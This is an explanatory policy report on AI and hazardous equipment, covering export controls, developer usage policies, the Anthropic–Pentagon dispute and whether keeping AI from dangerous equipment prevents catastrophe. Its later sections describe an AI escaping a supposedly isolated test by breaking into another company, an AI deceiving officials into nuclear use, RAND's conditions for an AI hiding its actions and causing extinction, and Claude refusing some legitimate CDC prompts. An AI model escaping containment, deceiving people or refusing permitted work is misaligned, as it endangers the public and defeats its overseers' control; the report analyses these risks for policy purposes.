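The gap may also matter less than it appears. Brockmann and colleagues expect cloud laboratories to help mainly with developing and testing a weapon, since large-scale production would probably attract attention. Customers also still need laboratory experience to plan an experiment and recognise when it is failing. AI models could reduce that need as they get better at planning experiments, but the chance of detecting large-scale production depends more on what the laboratory's staff notice.

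### A precedent from computer chips

BIS has already extended one export control to remote use. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give companies based in China or certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls this a "logical extension of existing controls", because those companies already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves.

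The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later starts serving such a company, it may need permission for chips it already has, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Chip exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

A similar rule could apply to exported laboratory equipment. A company in Singapore that bought a listed fermenter would then need permission before letting a restricted foreign customer run it. Such a rule would be harder to write than the chip rule. Officials can add up the processing power a data centre provides and compare it with a fixed threshold. No comparable number measures the danger of a laboratory service, because an hour on a fermenter could be part of a vaccine project or a weapons programme.

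The rule would also not cover the laboratory in Boston, because its equipment was never exported. To cover it, governments would have to treat the service itself as an export. A single project, such as the one GPT-5 directed at Ginkgo, can test tens of thousands of mixtures, so licensing each experiment would be unworkable, and a licence would have to cover a customer or a project. As a more modest start, Brockmann and colleagues recommend that the Australia Group's members discuss how their licensing rules apply to online access.

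According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the same November rule removed a control on the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. BIS had never enforced the control. The American list covers the most advanced chips and some of the machines that a model might operate, but it no longer covers model weights.

### Delay, denial and cost

Export controls work best when few countries make a product and all of them restrict it. The Australia Group comes closer to this than the 2025 American rule because its 43 participants share a control list. But China, which makes a great deal of chemical and laboratory equipment, isn't a member, though it has its own export controls.

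An export control only delays a determined country that can eventually make the product itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that China would buy 100 American instruments a year. After a ban, Chinese manufacturers replace none of them in the first year, half in the second and all of them from the third. China ends up 150 instruments short, and the shortfall stops growing after two years. The American companies lose 100 sales every year, or 1,000 in a decade. A control can therefore be worth having at first but not later.

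A two-year delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for instance by improving vaccines or the screening of DNA orders. Export controls could also speed up the replacement of American products, because Chinese manufacturers gain the customers who can no longer buy them. BIS seems to accept this argument at least sometimes, since it relaxed the drone rules partly because of foreign competition.

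Some of the burden of export controls falls on civilian scientists. BIS expected the instrument rule to add about 1,170 licences a year and 580 hours of paperwork, or half an hour per application, but this estimate excludes the time spent waiting for a licence. If each application delayed one instrument by 40 days, scientists would lose a total of 128 years of instrument use annually. Most of these scientists would be studying cancer, immunity or new drugs. A refusal does more harm than a delay, but the scientist may be able to buy a similar instrument from another country.

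Ordinary robots are the hardest problem for export controls meant to restrain AI. A basic liquid-handling robot needs no special resistance to radiation or explosives, so it falls below every control threshold for robots. It is also fairly harmless in an ordinary laboratory. The danger arises when the robot is combined with a dangerous material and a person or AI system that knows how to use them. Export lists cover goods one entry at a time, and lowering the threshold enough to cover this robot would mean requiring licences for a large share of the world's laboratory automation.

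Licensing officials can attach conditions to a licence for equipment that is already on a control list, without changing the thresholds. They could require the buyer to disclose whether software will direct the machine, to keep a person in charge of it and to report any change. Such conditions would suit hot-cell manipulators and large fermenters, since relatively few are sold. Compliance would be difficult to check, as with launch software, because the buyer could replace the program soon after an inspector left.

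## Limits that AI developers place on their own systems

Export officials can rarely check which program a buyer has connected to a robot. The program's developer is better placed because it can set conditions before anyone connects the program to anything, and can sometimes see how customers use the program.

### Who can waive a limit

A contractual limit is a condition in the terms of use, and a customer who breaks it may lose access. A technical limit changes what the model or the service will do. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, add a filter that blocks certain answers, or withhold a function, such as running code. An access limit reserves a model, or a version with fewer safeguards, for users the developer has vetted. OpenAI (2026) similarly distinguishes "policy-level restrictions" on customers from "model-level safeguards".

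The developer can waive any of these limits on a service it hosts by signing a special contract, switching off a filter or admitting another user to the vetted group. A customer can't waive them, though a dishonest one can break the contract and might not be caught.

A developer has less power over a model once it runs on someone else's computers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this limit for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's Claude model for national-security agencies. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for defence work is "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing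 it and can't directly see what the military does with the model.

### What the usage policies forbid

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is almost two years older. The table gives each policy's operative words and what each clause restricts.

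| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No use to "develop, produce, modify, design, or test weapons" (purpose), or to operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" (role) | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" (purpose) | No class of weapon named; no content that facilitates "violent extremism or terrorism" (purpose) |
| Hazardous biology and chemistry | No changes to agents to "adjust or optimize their lethality, transmissibility, virulence" (purpose) | Included in the weapons clause (purpose) | No "instructions for synthesising or accessing illegal or regulated substances" (purpose) |
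| Critical infrastructure | No help with its "destruction or disruption" (purpose) | No automation of high-stakes actions "without human review" (role) | No "disruption to Google's or others' infrastructure" (purpose) |
| Operating dangerous equipment | Allowed, if limits are "independent of model output" (connection) | Human review, if the action is high-stakes (role) | Not mentioned |

Most of the clauses forbid using the AI for certain purposes. They apply to a customer who wants to poison a town, but not to an honest plant owner whose AI controller releases the same gas by mistake. Customers can also easily hide their purpose, for example by describing a weapons project as pest control.

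Only Anthropic has detailed rules for connecting a model to equipment. They apply when hardware that could injure people acts on the model's output without human approval. Such hardware includes industrial process equipment and devices that release or mix hazardous chemicals or biological materials. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic fails. Any limits on conditions such as temperature and pressure must be enforced by the equipment or by a controller that doesn't depend on the model.

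These rules cover AI that controls equipment but mostly not AI that advises or plans. They exempt models that only monitor equipment and models whose commands a qualified person reviews before the equipment carries them out. They also exempt laboratory robots that handle harmless materials inside enclosed instruments, an exemption that probably covers the experiments GPT-5 directed at Ginkgo. When AI is the controller, the rules require a human on the loop, which seems reasonable for a reactor with a separate safety system.

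The rules apply to a model that can "arm, disarm, trigger, or override" emergency shutoffs, so they evidently allow a customer who meets the conditions to connect a model to these shutoffs. But a shutoff that the model can override isn't independent of it, so the plant would need another device to enforce its limits.

The rules are also new. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* explained that the company's high-risk requirements applied to outputs that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The requirements would not have covered a chemical company that used Claude to run a reactor.

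OpenAI's clause on automation sounds stricter than Anthropic's because it calls for human review, and a person who can stop a machine hasn't necessarily reviewed what it does. The clause covers actions that materially affect people's safety, and lists critical infrastructure and "product safety components" among the sensitive areas. But it doesn't specify whether someone must review every action or can approve the automation once. Reviewing every action would rule out automating any process that needs constant adjustment, while a single approval would be a weaker requirement than Anthropic's.

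Google's general policy requires human supervision of automated decisions that harm individual rights, in areas like employment and housing. This requirement would not normally cover a decision to open a valve at a chemical plant.

All three companies can make exceptions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI grants exceptions to named partners for particular uses, and requires its own approval for any national-security purpose. Google may allow a use if "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm. Each company's policy lets it make these decisions without outside agreement.

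### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

A usage policy can apply to both strong and weak models, but a model that could guide an expert chemist needs more safeguards than one that barely understands chemistry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* addresses catastrophic risks by tying safeguards to what a model can do. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* acknowledges that the policy is voluntary and explains that its capability thresholds "map to required security and deployment mitigations". Security mitigations make the model harder to steal, and deployment mitigations, such as filters, limit what users can get from it.

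Anthropic tests new models to judge whether they have reached thresholds that require matching safeguards. There are two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do much more damage. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so the model needed only the first of the two sets of safeguards.

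A finding about whether a model has reached a danger threshold is more a judgement than a measurement. Nobody can ethically test whether a novice could build a weapon with the model's help, so evaluators rely on written questions, harmless substitute tasks and expert opinion. In an invented example, tests put a model at 47 on a scale where the threshold is 50, with a standard error of 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution and there is no other evidence, the chance that the model is really above the threshold is about 27%. A cautious developer would apply the stricter safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

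The company also evaluates its own work. It publishes risk reports, with some redactions, and "aims" to have independent outsiders review them. Outside review would matter most for a model just below a threshold, because the company then has the most to gain from finding that the model hasn't reached it.

The CB thresholds measure how much a model could help someone make weapons, not how well it runs equipment, so a model far below CB-1 could still mismanage a chlorine reactor.

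### Vetted biologists and open design tools

Safeguards on biology can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the issue.

Anthropic now offers a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which users can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. The program relaxes a technical limit for vetted users but doesn't appear to change the contractual limit, under which they still may not "adjust" the virulence of an agent. Read literally, that rule forbids even weakening a virus to make a vaccine, though Anthropic presumably doesn't intend this.

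How much it reduces the danger to offer weaker safeguards only to vetted users depends on who applies. Suppose 100 of a service's users mean harm and the programme admits one user in 10,000. If malicious users were no more likely to apply than anyone else, the programme would contain 0.01 of them on average, even without checks. But they have more reason than most to want weaker safeguards. If all 100 applied and the checks rejected 95% of them, the programme would admit five.

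Specialised biological design tools, which generate sequences for proteins or whole genomes, have far fewer safeguards. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in 2025 that only about 3% of some 375 biological AI models had any. Many come from university groups that publish the finished model for anyone to download, and a small academic team can't easily run filters or vet users.

Developers who release a model openly can leave dangerous material out of its training data. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, did this with its genome model Evo 2, excluding viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. This makes the model less useful for designing such viruses, but anyone with a copy can train it on other data. Developers who host a tool on their own servers can do more, including asking institutions to vouch for users, as *Know Your Scientist* proposes.

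Strict safeguards on Claude do little to stop an expert who can take the same design problem to an open tool. They do more to stop a novice, who needs explanations as well as a DNA sequence. Either would still have to get the DNA made, and a supplier might refuse the order.

### The Pentagon and two contractual limits

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic give up two contractual limits. The terms of Claude Gov, which the department had used since March 2025, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern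 District of California.

Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department objected to giving a supplier a veto over lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said that Anthropic's leaders, at a meeting in December 2025, had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. If that is accurate, it was his best argument, because a commander may have no time to call. Michael also warned in the memo that Anthropic might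 disable or alter Claude during a war. The department later backed away from this claim, and nobody now disputes that Anthropic has no access to the model once the military has installed it.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead treat it as essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and in early March the department formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

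Nuclear agencies complied quickly. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, told its teams to pause work that used a Claude model. Nothing in the order indicates that either agency had found a fault in Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not fit one law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". But she noted that the department is free to choose another supplier.

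The case under the second law went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

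Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The court's majority noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised.

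Lin emphasised that Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude after delivery, while the appeals court was concerned with what Anthropic could train into it beforehand. Both are right about the technology, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. All the major developers train their models to refuse some requests, so the appeals court's reasoning could apply to any of them. Anthropic goes further in its petition for a rehearing, claiming that the ruling "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

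The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, and until it does, the department can exclude Claude from its contracts. Contractors need to remove Claude from that work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, and other agencies may still use it.

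### When the customer insists on any lawful use

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. It listed three "red lines" (mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions) and criticised rivals for relying mainly on usage policies. But the contract wording OpenAI published permits all lawful purposes, and it bars AI from independently controlling autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. The department can rewrite the main policy, Directive 3000.09. Amodei reportedly called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

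A developer's refusal keeps AI out of a military task only if every capable rival also refuses. If five developers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all five would refuse about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). Their actual choices aren't independent, because the others have seen how refusing hurt Anthropic.

Permitting "any lawful use" of a model doesn't let a government use it to make biological or chemical weapons, because American law prohibits making them. But the government may lawfully build nuclear weapons and plan their use, so a developer that drops its own weapons clause gives up more protection against nuclear misuse than against biological warfare. Anthropic's two remaining restrictions wouldn't replace much of that protection. The restriction on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably cover a program that launched a missile by itself, but it would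 not cover one that ranked a president's options.

### An open-weight model on private machines

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and change it, but the developer can still attach a contract. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a family of medical models, prohibits "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities" and applies the same ban to models that users derive from the originals. Google would have grounds to sue a user who broke these terms, but it would first have to find out about the breach, and it couldn't delete the user's copy.

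Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to a private copy of a model. The copy keeps its refusal training, but its owner can alter that by training the model further. An access limit works only until the first public release. The developer's most important decision is therefore whether to publish a model at all. If tests later show that the model was above a danger threshold, the developer can't change the copies already released.

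Anthropic similarly lacked control over Claude Gov, since it couldn't see the prompts or shut the model down. But it knew who had the model and could refuse to supply the next version. The publisher of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who is using it or what equipment they have.

### A general model inside plant software

Suppose a software company sells a control program for chemical plants and uses a general language model to choose the settings. The plant's owner buys the program without dealing with the model's developer. Every 15 minutes, the program sends the model a list of temperatures and levels, and the model returns a number that sets a valve.

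Refusal training and filters are nearly useless here, because the request is innocent and a disastrous answer looks just like a good one. The developer may not even be able to tell whether the numbers come from a real plant or a simulator. Vetting the customer doesn't help either, because the customer is an honest software company and the danger is that the AI will make a mistake.

The remaining limit is the contract. Anthropic applies its policy to businesses that build on its models and to the people who use their products, so the rules on independent limits should bind both the software company and the plant. OpenAI requires approval from a business that gives others direct access to its models, but not from one that only uses a model to power its own product. OpenAI could therefore supply the model for years without learning that a chemical plant depended on it. Its rule on human review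 would still apply if the plant's owner knew about the rule.

Anthropic may suspend a customer it suspects of breaking its policy, so enforcing the contract could leave a plant without its controller, with no warning. Government action can also cut off access suddenly. After Trump's order in February, some federal agencies blocked Claude the same day, although the order gave agencies already using it up to six months. A plant that relies on such a model therefore needs to be able to fall back to conventional or manual control, as CISA recommends.

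## Can catastrophe be prevented by keeping AI away from dangerous equipment?

A developer's contract may fail to keep a model out of a chemical plant, but the plant's owner can simply decline to connect it. Many people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe rely on this point. Software can't poison anyone by itself, and nobody has to give it equipment that could. The full argument has four premises:

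1. Mass physical harm requires hazardous material or equipment.
2. Few institutions hold it, and they hold it under rules.
3. Those institutions will keep AI from controlling it.
4. An AI without direct control can't get the same effect through people, suppliers or networks.

The conclusion depends on all four premises being true. Someone who thought each was 90% likely, and independent of the others, would be only about 66% confident that all four are true.

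Few writers state the whole argument, but parts of it are common. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker ridiculed the idea that people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Governments that promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches expect similar restraint from themselves. A RAND paper on robots and advanced AI is more guarded. It suggests that existing good practice for computer-controlled machines could reduce the risks "if properly applied".

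The premise that mass harm requires hazardous equipment is nearly true by definition, but only if "equipment" is understood broadly. In a RAND exercise scenario, AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. A long power failure in winter could kill many people, even though a power grid contains no poison. If the term covers the systems at every water and power company, it is no longer true that few institutions have hazardous equipment.

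### RAND's conditions for extinction

The most detailed study supporting the argument is RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. His team of three asked whether an AI could exterminate humanity through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that nuclear war would leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, but they could not rule out extinction from pathogens or heating.

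The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers were dead. This seems to favour the argument, because an AI that never controlled the physical systems would lack one of the four.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* gives the report's wording of this condition as the "ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems". An owner could give an AI that ability by connecting it, but the AI could also break in without anyone's permission.

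Extinction is also much harder to cause than catastrophe. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. RAND wouldn't count that as extinction, although about eight billion people would have died. Smaller disasters don't require most of the conditions that extinction does.

| What the AI would need | For extinction, according to RAND | For an event that kills thousands |
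|---|---|---|
| The aim of causing it | Yes | No, because an accident is enough |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes | Somebody must operate them, but it need not be the AI |
| Ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Yes | No, if it already runs the equipment |
| Ability to run without human maintainers | Yes | No |

The 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, though nobody planned it. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service at the time. An AI controller would not need hostile aims or skill at deception to cause a similar accident.

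Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research. He doesn't claim that keeping AI away from dangerous equipment would be enough to prevent catastrophe. He rejects halting AI development because people want its benefits.

### How many institutions would have to behave well

Keeping AI away from dangerous equipment can prevent catastrophe only if every holder does it, which becomes less likely as the number of holders rises. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Roughly 230 American sites are registered to hold select agents, and officials had classed about 3,200 American chemical facilities as high-risk before the chemical-security programme lapsed in 2023.

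Suppose that each year, each of $n$ holders of dangerous equipment has a probability $p = 1/1{,}000$ of letting an AI control something it shouldn't. If their lapses are independent, the probability of at least one lapse in a year is $1-(1-p)^n$.

| Holders | Number | Chance of at least one lapse a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states | 9 | 0.9% |
| American select-agent sites | about 230 | 21% |
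| American high-risk chemical sites | about 3,200 | 96% |

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented and probably shouldn't be the same in each row, since a nuclear command takes more care than a small chemical company. A lapse at one chemical site would also usually do far less damage than one in a nuclear arsenal. Still, it is fair to describe nuclear weapons, but not toxic chemicals, as being in few hands.

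Laboratory automation is spreading. Many schools could afford a basic liquid-handling robot, and nobody needs a licence to own one. This undermines the claim that equipment is scarce, though dangerous materials may still be scarce.

A robot's capabilities can also change after it is bought. The RAND paper on robots warns that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving AI-enabled adversaries. A survey of which institutions had connected AI to their machines could therefore be out of date within a day.

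### Lapses at careful institutions

The argument also depends on institutions following their own rules for years. American nuclear forces and government virus laboratories are among the most closely regulated in the world, and both have had serious lapses that involved no AI.

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. All were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but the six under one wing carried nuclear ones. An officer who inspected the load before take-off looked only under the other wing. The bomber stood at Minot overnight, flew to Louisiana the next day and stood there for hours before a ground crew noticed the nuclear warheads. By then they had been missing from storage for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

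Several teams had skipped or shortened a required check. If five separate checks each independently missed a wrong missile one time in 20, all five would miss it about once in 3 million. But a crew that expects dummies and assumes the previous crew has looked will tend to repeat the previous crew's mistake. Checks on whether a program has access to a machine have the same weakness, and they must also find network connections, which are harder to see than missiles.

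The warheads' locks and switches stayed in place throughout, so the incident is evidence against relying on custody procedures and weak evidence for relying on barriers inside the weapon.

In 2014, laboratories run by the agencies that set American biosafety standards had a series of lapses. In June, the CDC announced that more than 70 of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. One of its laboratories had believed the bacteria were dead, without waiting long enough to be sure, and passed samples to others with weaker containment. Nobody fell ill. In July, the CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had sent out a mild influenza virus contaminated with a dangerous bird flu.

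That same month, officials announced the discovery of six vials labelled as smallpox in an old storage room on the NIH campus. The vials dated from the 1950s, and two still contained live virus. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep smallpox. An institution can't keep AI or anyone else away from material it doesn't know it has.

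These cases show that prestige and strict rules don't guarantee compliance. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they are well known because of their failures and nobody counts the days when nothing goes wrong.

In October 2026, GAO, the congressional auditor, published its review of ten Pentagon AI projects. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six "tenets" of responsible AI, and six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in the field, according to KJZZ. A 2021 memo sets out the tenets, and GAO's Alissa Czyz distinguished that memo from a binding department instruction.

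The office that is supposed to promote the tenets had also filled only three of its ten positions in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council of officials who work on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

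GAO's findings bear on dangerous equipment only indirectly. The projects do things like identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, and none is known to control a nuclear weapon. Some were at an early stage, and most officials reported at least first steps towards following the tenets. GAO reviewed only ten of more than 300 projects. Even if it had chosen them at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. The review does establish that a large military organisation can adopt principles for AI and then fail to carry out a good part of them for years.

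Taken literally, the prediction that institutions will keep AI away from the controls has already failed in the chemical industry. ENEOS let a learning algorithm operate the valves of its butadiene column, though it kept separate interlocks, which may have made the decision sensible.

### Why holders automate anyway

Owners have reasons to connect AI to dangerous equipment even when they understand the risk. A company that goes without the benefits Yokogawa advertises may lose business to a competitor that accepts them.

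The company also doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose an AI controller saves a company $2 million a year and adds a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so society would be better off without the controller. But if the company is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100,000 a year and it gains $1.9 million a year on average by installing the controller. The company's own prudence wouldn't correct this, but compulsory insurance or a regulator could.

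Military competition works similarly, except that no regulator oversees the competitors. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He was talking about military AI in general, but a state that came to believe a rival had automated its nuclear forces would feel the same pressure to automate its own.

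GAO linked responsible AI practices to faster adoption, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, presumably because commanders will use a system sooner if they trust it. This gives the Pentagon a reason to test AI properly, but not to keep it away from weapons.

### Harm without direct control

An AI with no access to dangerous equipment could still affect it through the people who are allowed to use it. According to The Sociable, RAND's analysis of nuclear war includes the possibility that an AI could bring about nuclear use by deceiving people, as well as the possibilities that a government could put AI into the chain of decisions or that an AI could gain unauthorised control. An AI might spread false messages about an enemy's intentions or feed officials manipulated technical data. A president would then give the order and a crew would carry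 it out, without the AI having access to a launch system.

Suppliers can be a route too, since a company that runs one stage of an experiment may not know the purpose of the whole project. Networks are the third route, and confinement on a network can fail. In August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a supposedly isolated cyber test.

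There is now good evidence that AI can persuade people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were each paid to prepare for about eight hours.

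The debaters shifted opinions 8.3 points more than an unpolitical chat did, and the AI shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. In another experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much real money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

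Much of the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Changing someone's opinion of a policy or getting a small donation is very different from persuading a technician to break a safety rule. The participants had no duty to resist, no colleague beside them and no prison sentence to fear, so the experiments don't show how often an AI could recruit someone inside a dangerous facility. But the results do make it hard to assume that an AI would be worse at this than human con artists, who have talked their way past guards for centuries.

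An AI can also hold many conversations at once, so it could succeed even if it rarely persuades anyone. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning over any one person. If it approaches 1,000 people, each able to do the harm alone, the chance that at least one agrees is about 63%. If the same people work in 500 pairs and both members must agree, the chance falls to about 0.05%. The second figure assumes that the two members decide independently. It overstates the protection a two-person rule gives, because one convincing forged order could deceive both, but the rule would still help against an appeal to greed or resentment.

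### Skill, material and barriers

A person whom an AI persuades to help may still lack the ability to do the work. Much of the skill needed in biology is manual and hard to learn from written instructions. RAND's report concluded that in its pathogen scenario, an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act physically.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how far AI could make up for missing skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone on five tasks that together represented the steps of making a virus, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading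 language models with safety filters switched off. Those assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 novices with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This one-person difference could easily be chance. Participants with AI had trouble getting correct answers on the harder steps, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

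The trial can't show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Before the trial began, the researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed.

There are also signs of a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The researchers pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

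Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that advanced AI could do. The novices used the models available in mid-2025. Anthropic has since judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Users will probably also get better at asking models for help. The trial tested people working by hand, so it doesn't show what would happen if a planner like the one at Ginkgo sent instructions to robots.

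In other ways the trial made the task easier than it would be in practice. The laboratory was already equipped, the ingredients were in stock, and the participants didn't have to hide anything. Someone who wanted to cause harm would have to obtain controlled material, set up a place to work and avoid attention for months. Better advice would shorten some of this, but it wouldn't supply a select agent, open a coded lock or keep a relief valve shut.

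### What remains of the argument

Keeping AI away from dangerous equipment cannot guarantee that a catastrophe will be prevented. Chemical plants are numerous and some already use AI controllers, no institution can be certain of its own compliance, and people with legitimate access can be deceived. But the restraints do make a catastrophe less likely, because an AI that neither operates a hazardous system nor can alter its barriers can cause mass harm with it only if somebody helps or makes a mistake. This also gives people a chance to notice what is happening, as the ground crew in Louisiana eventually did.

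The condition about barriers is at least as important as the one about operation. Of the 3,200 chemical sites discussed earlier, about three a year wrongly let an AI take control. If each lapse led to one dangerous upset that the operators didn't stop, an independent safety system and a relief valve would both fail in the same upset about once in 7,100 years across all the sites, at the failure rates used earlier for a single vessel. If the AI could also disable the safety system, leaving only the relief valve, there would be an accident about every 31 years, even with owners breaking the rule against AI control no more often.

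Keeping AI away from equipment is most useful for nuclear launch, because few parties control the weapons, a mistake can't be undone, and an AI controller would offer little benefit in peacetime. Even there, it doesn't protect against a president believing a false warning. It is least useful for ordinary laboratory robots, because anyone can buy them and controlling the material matters much more.

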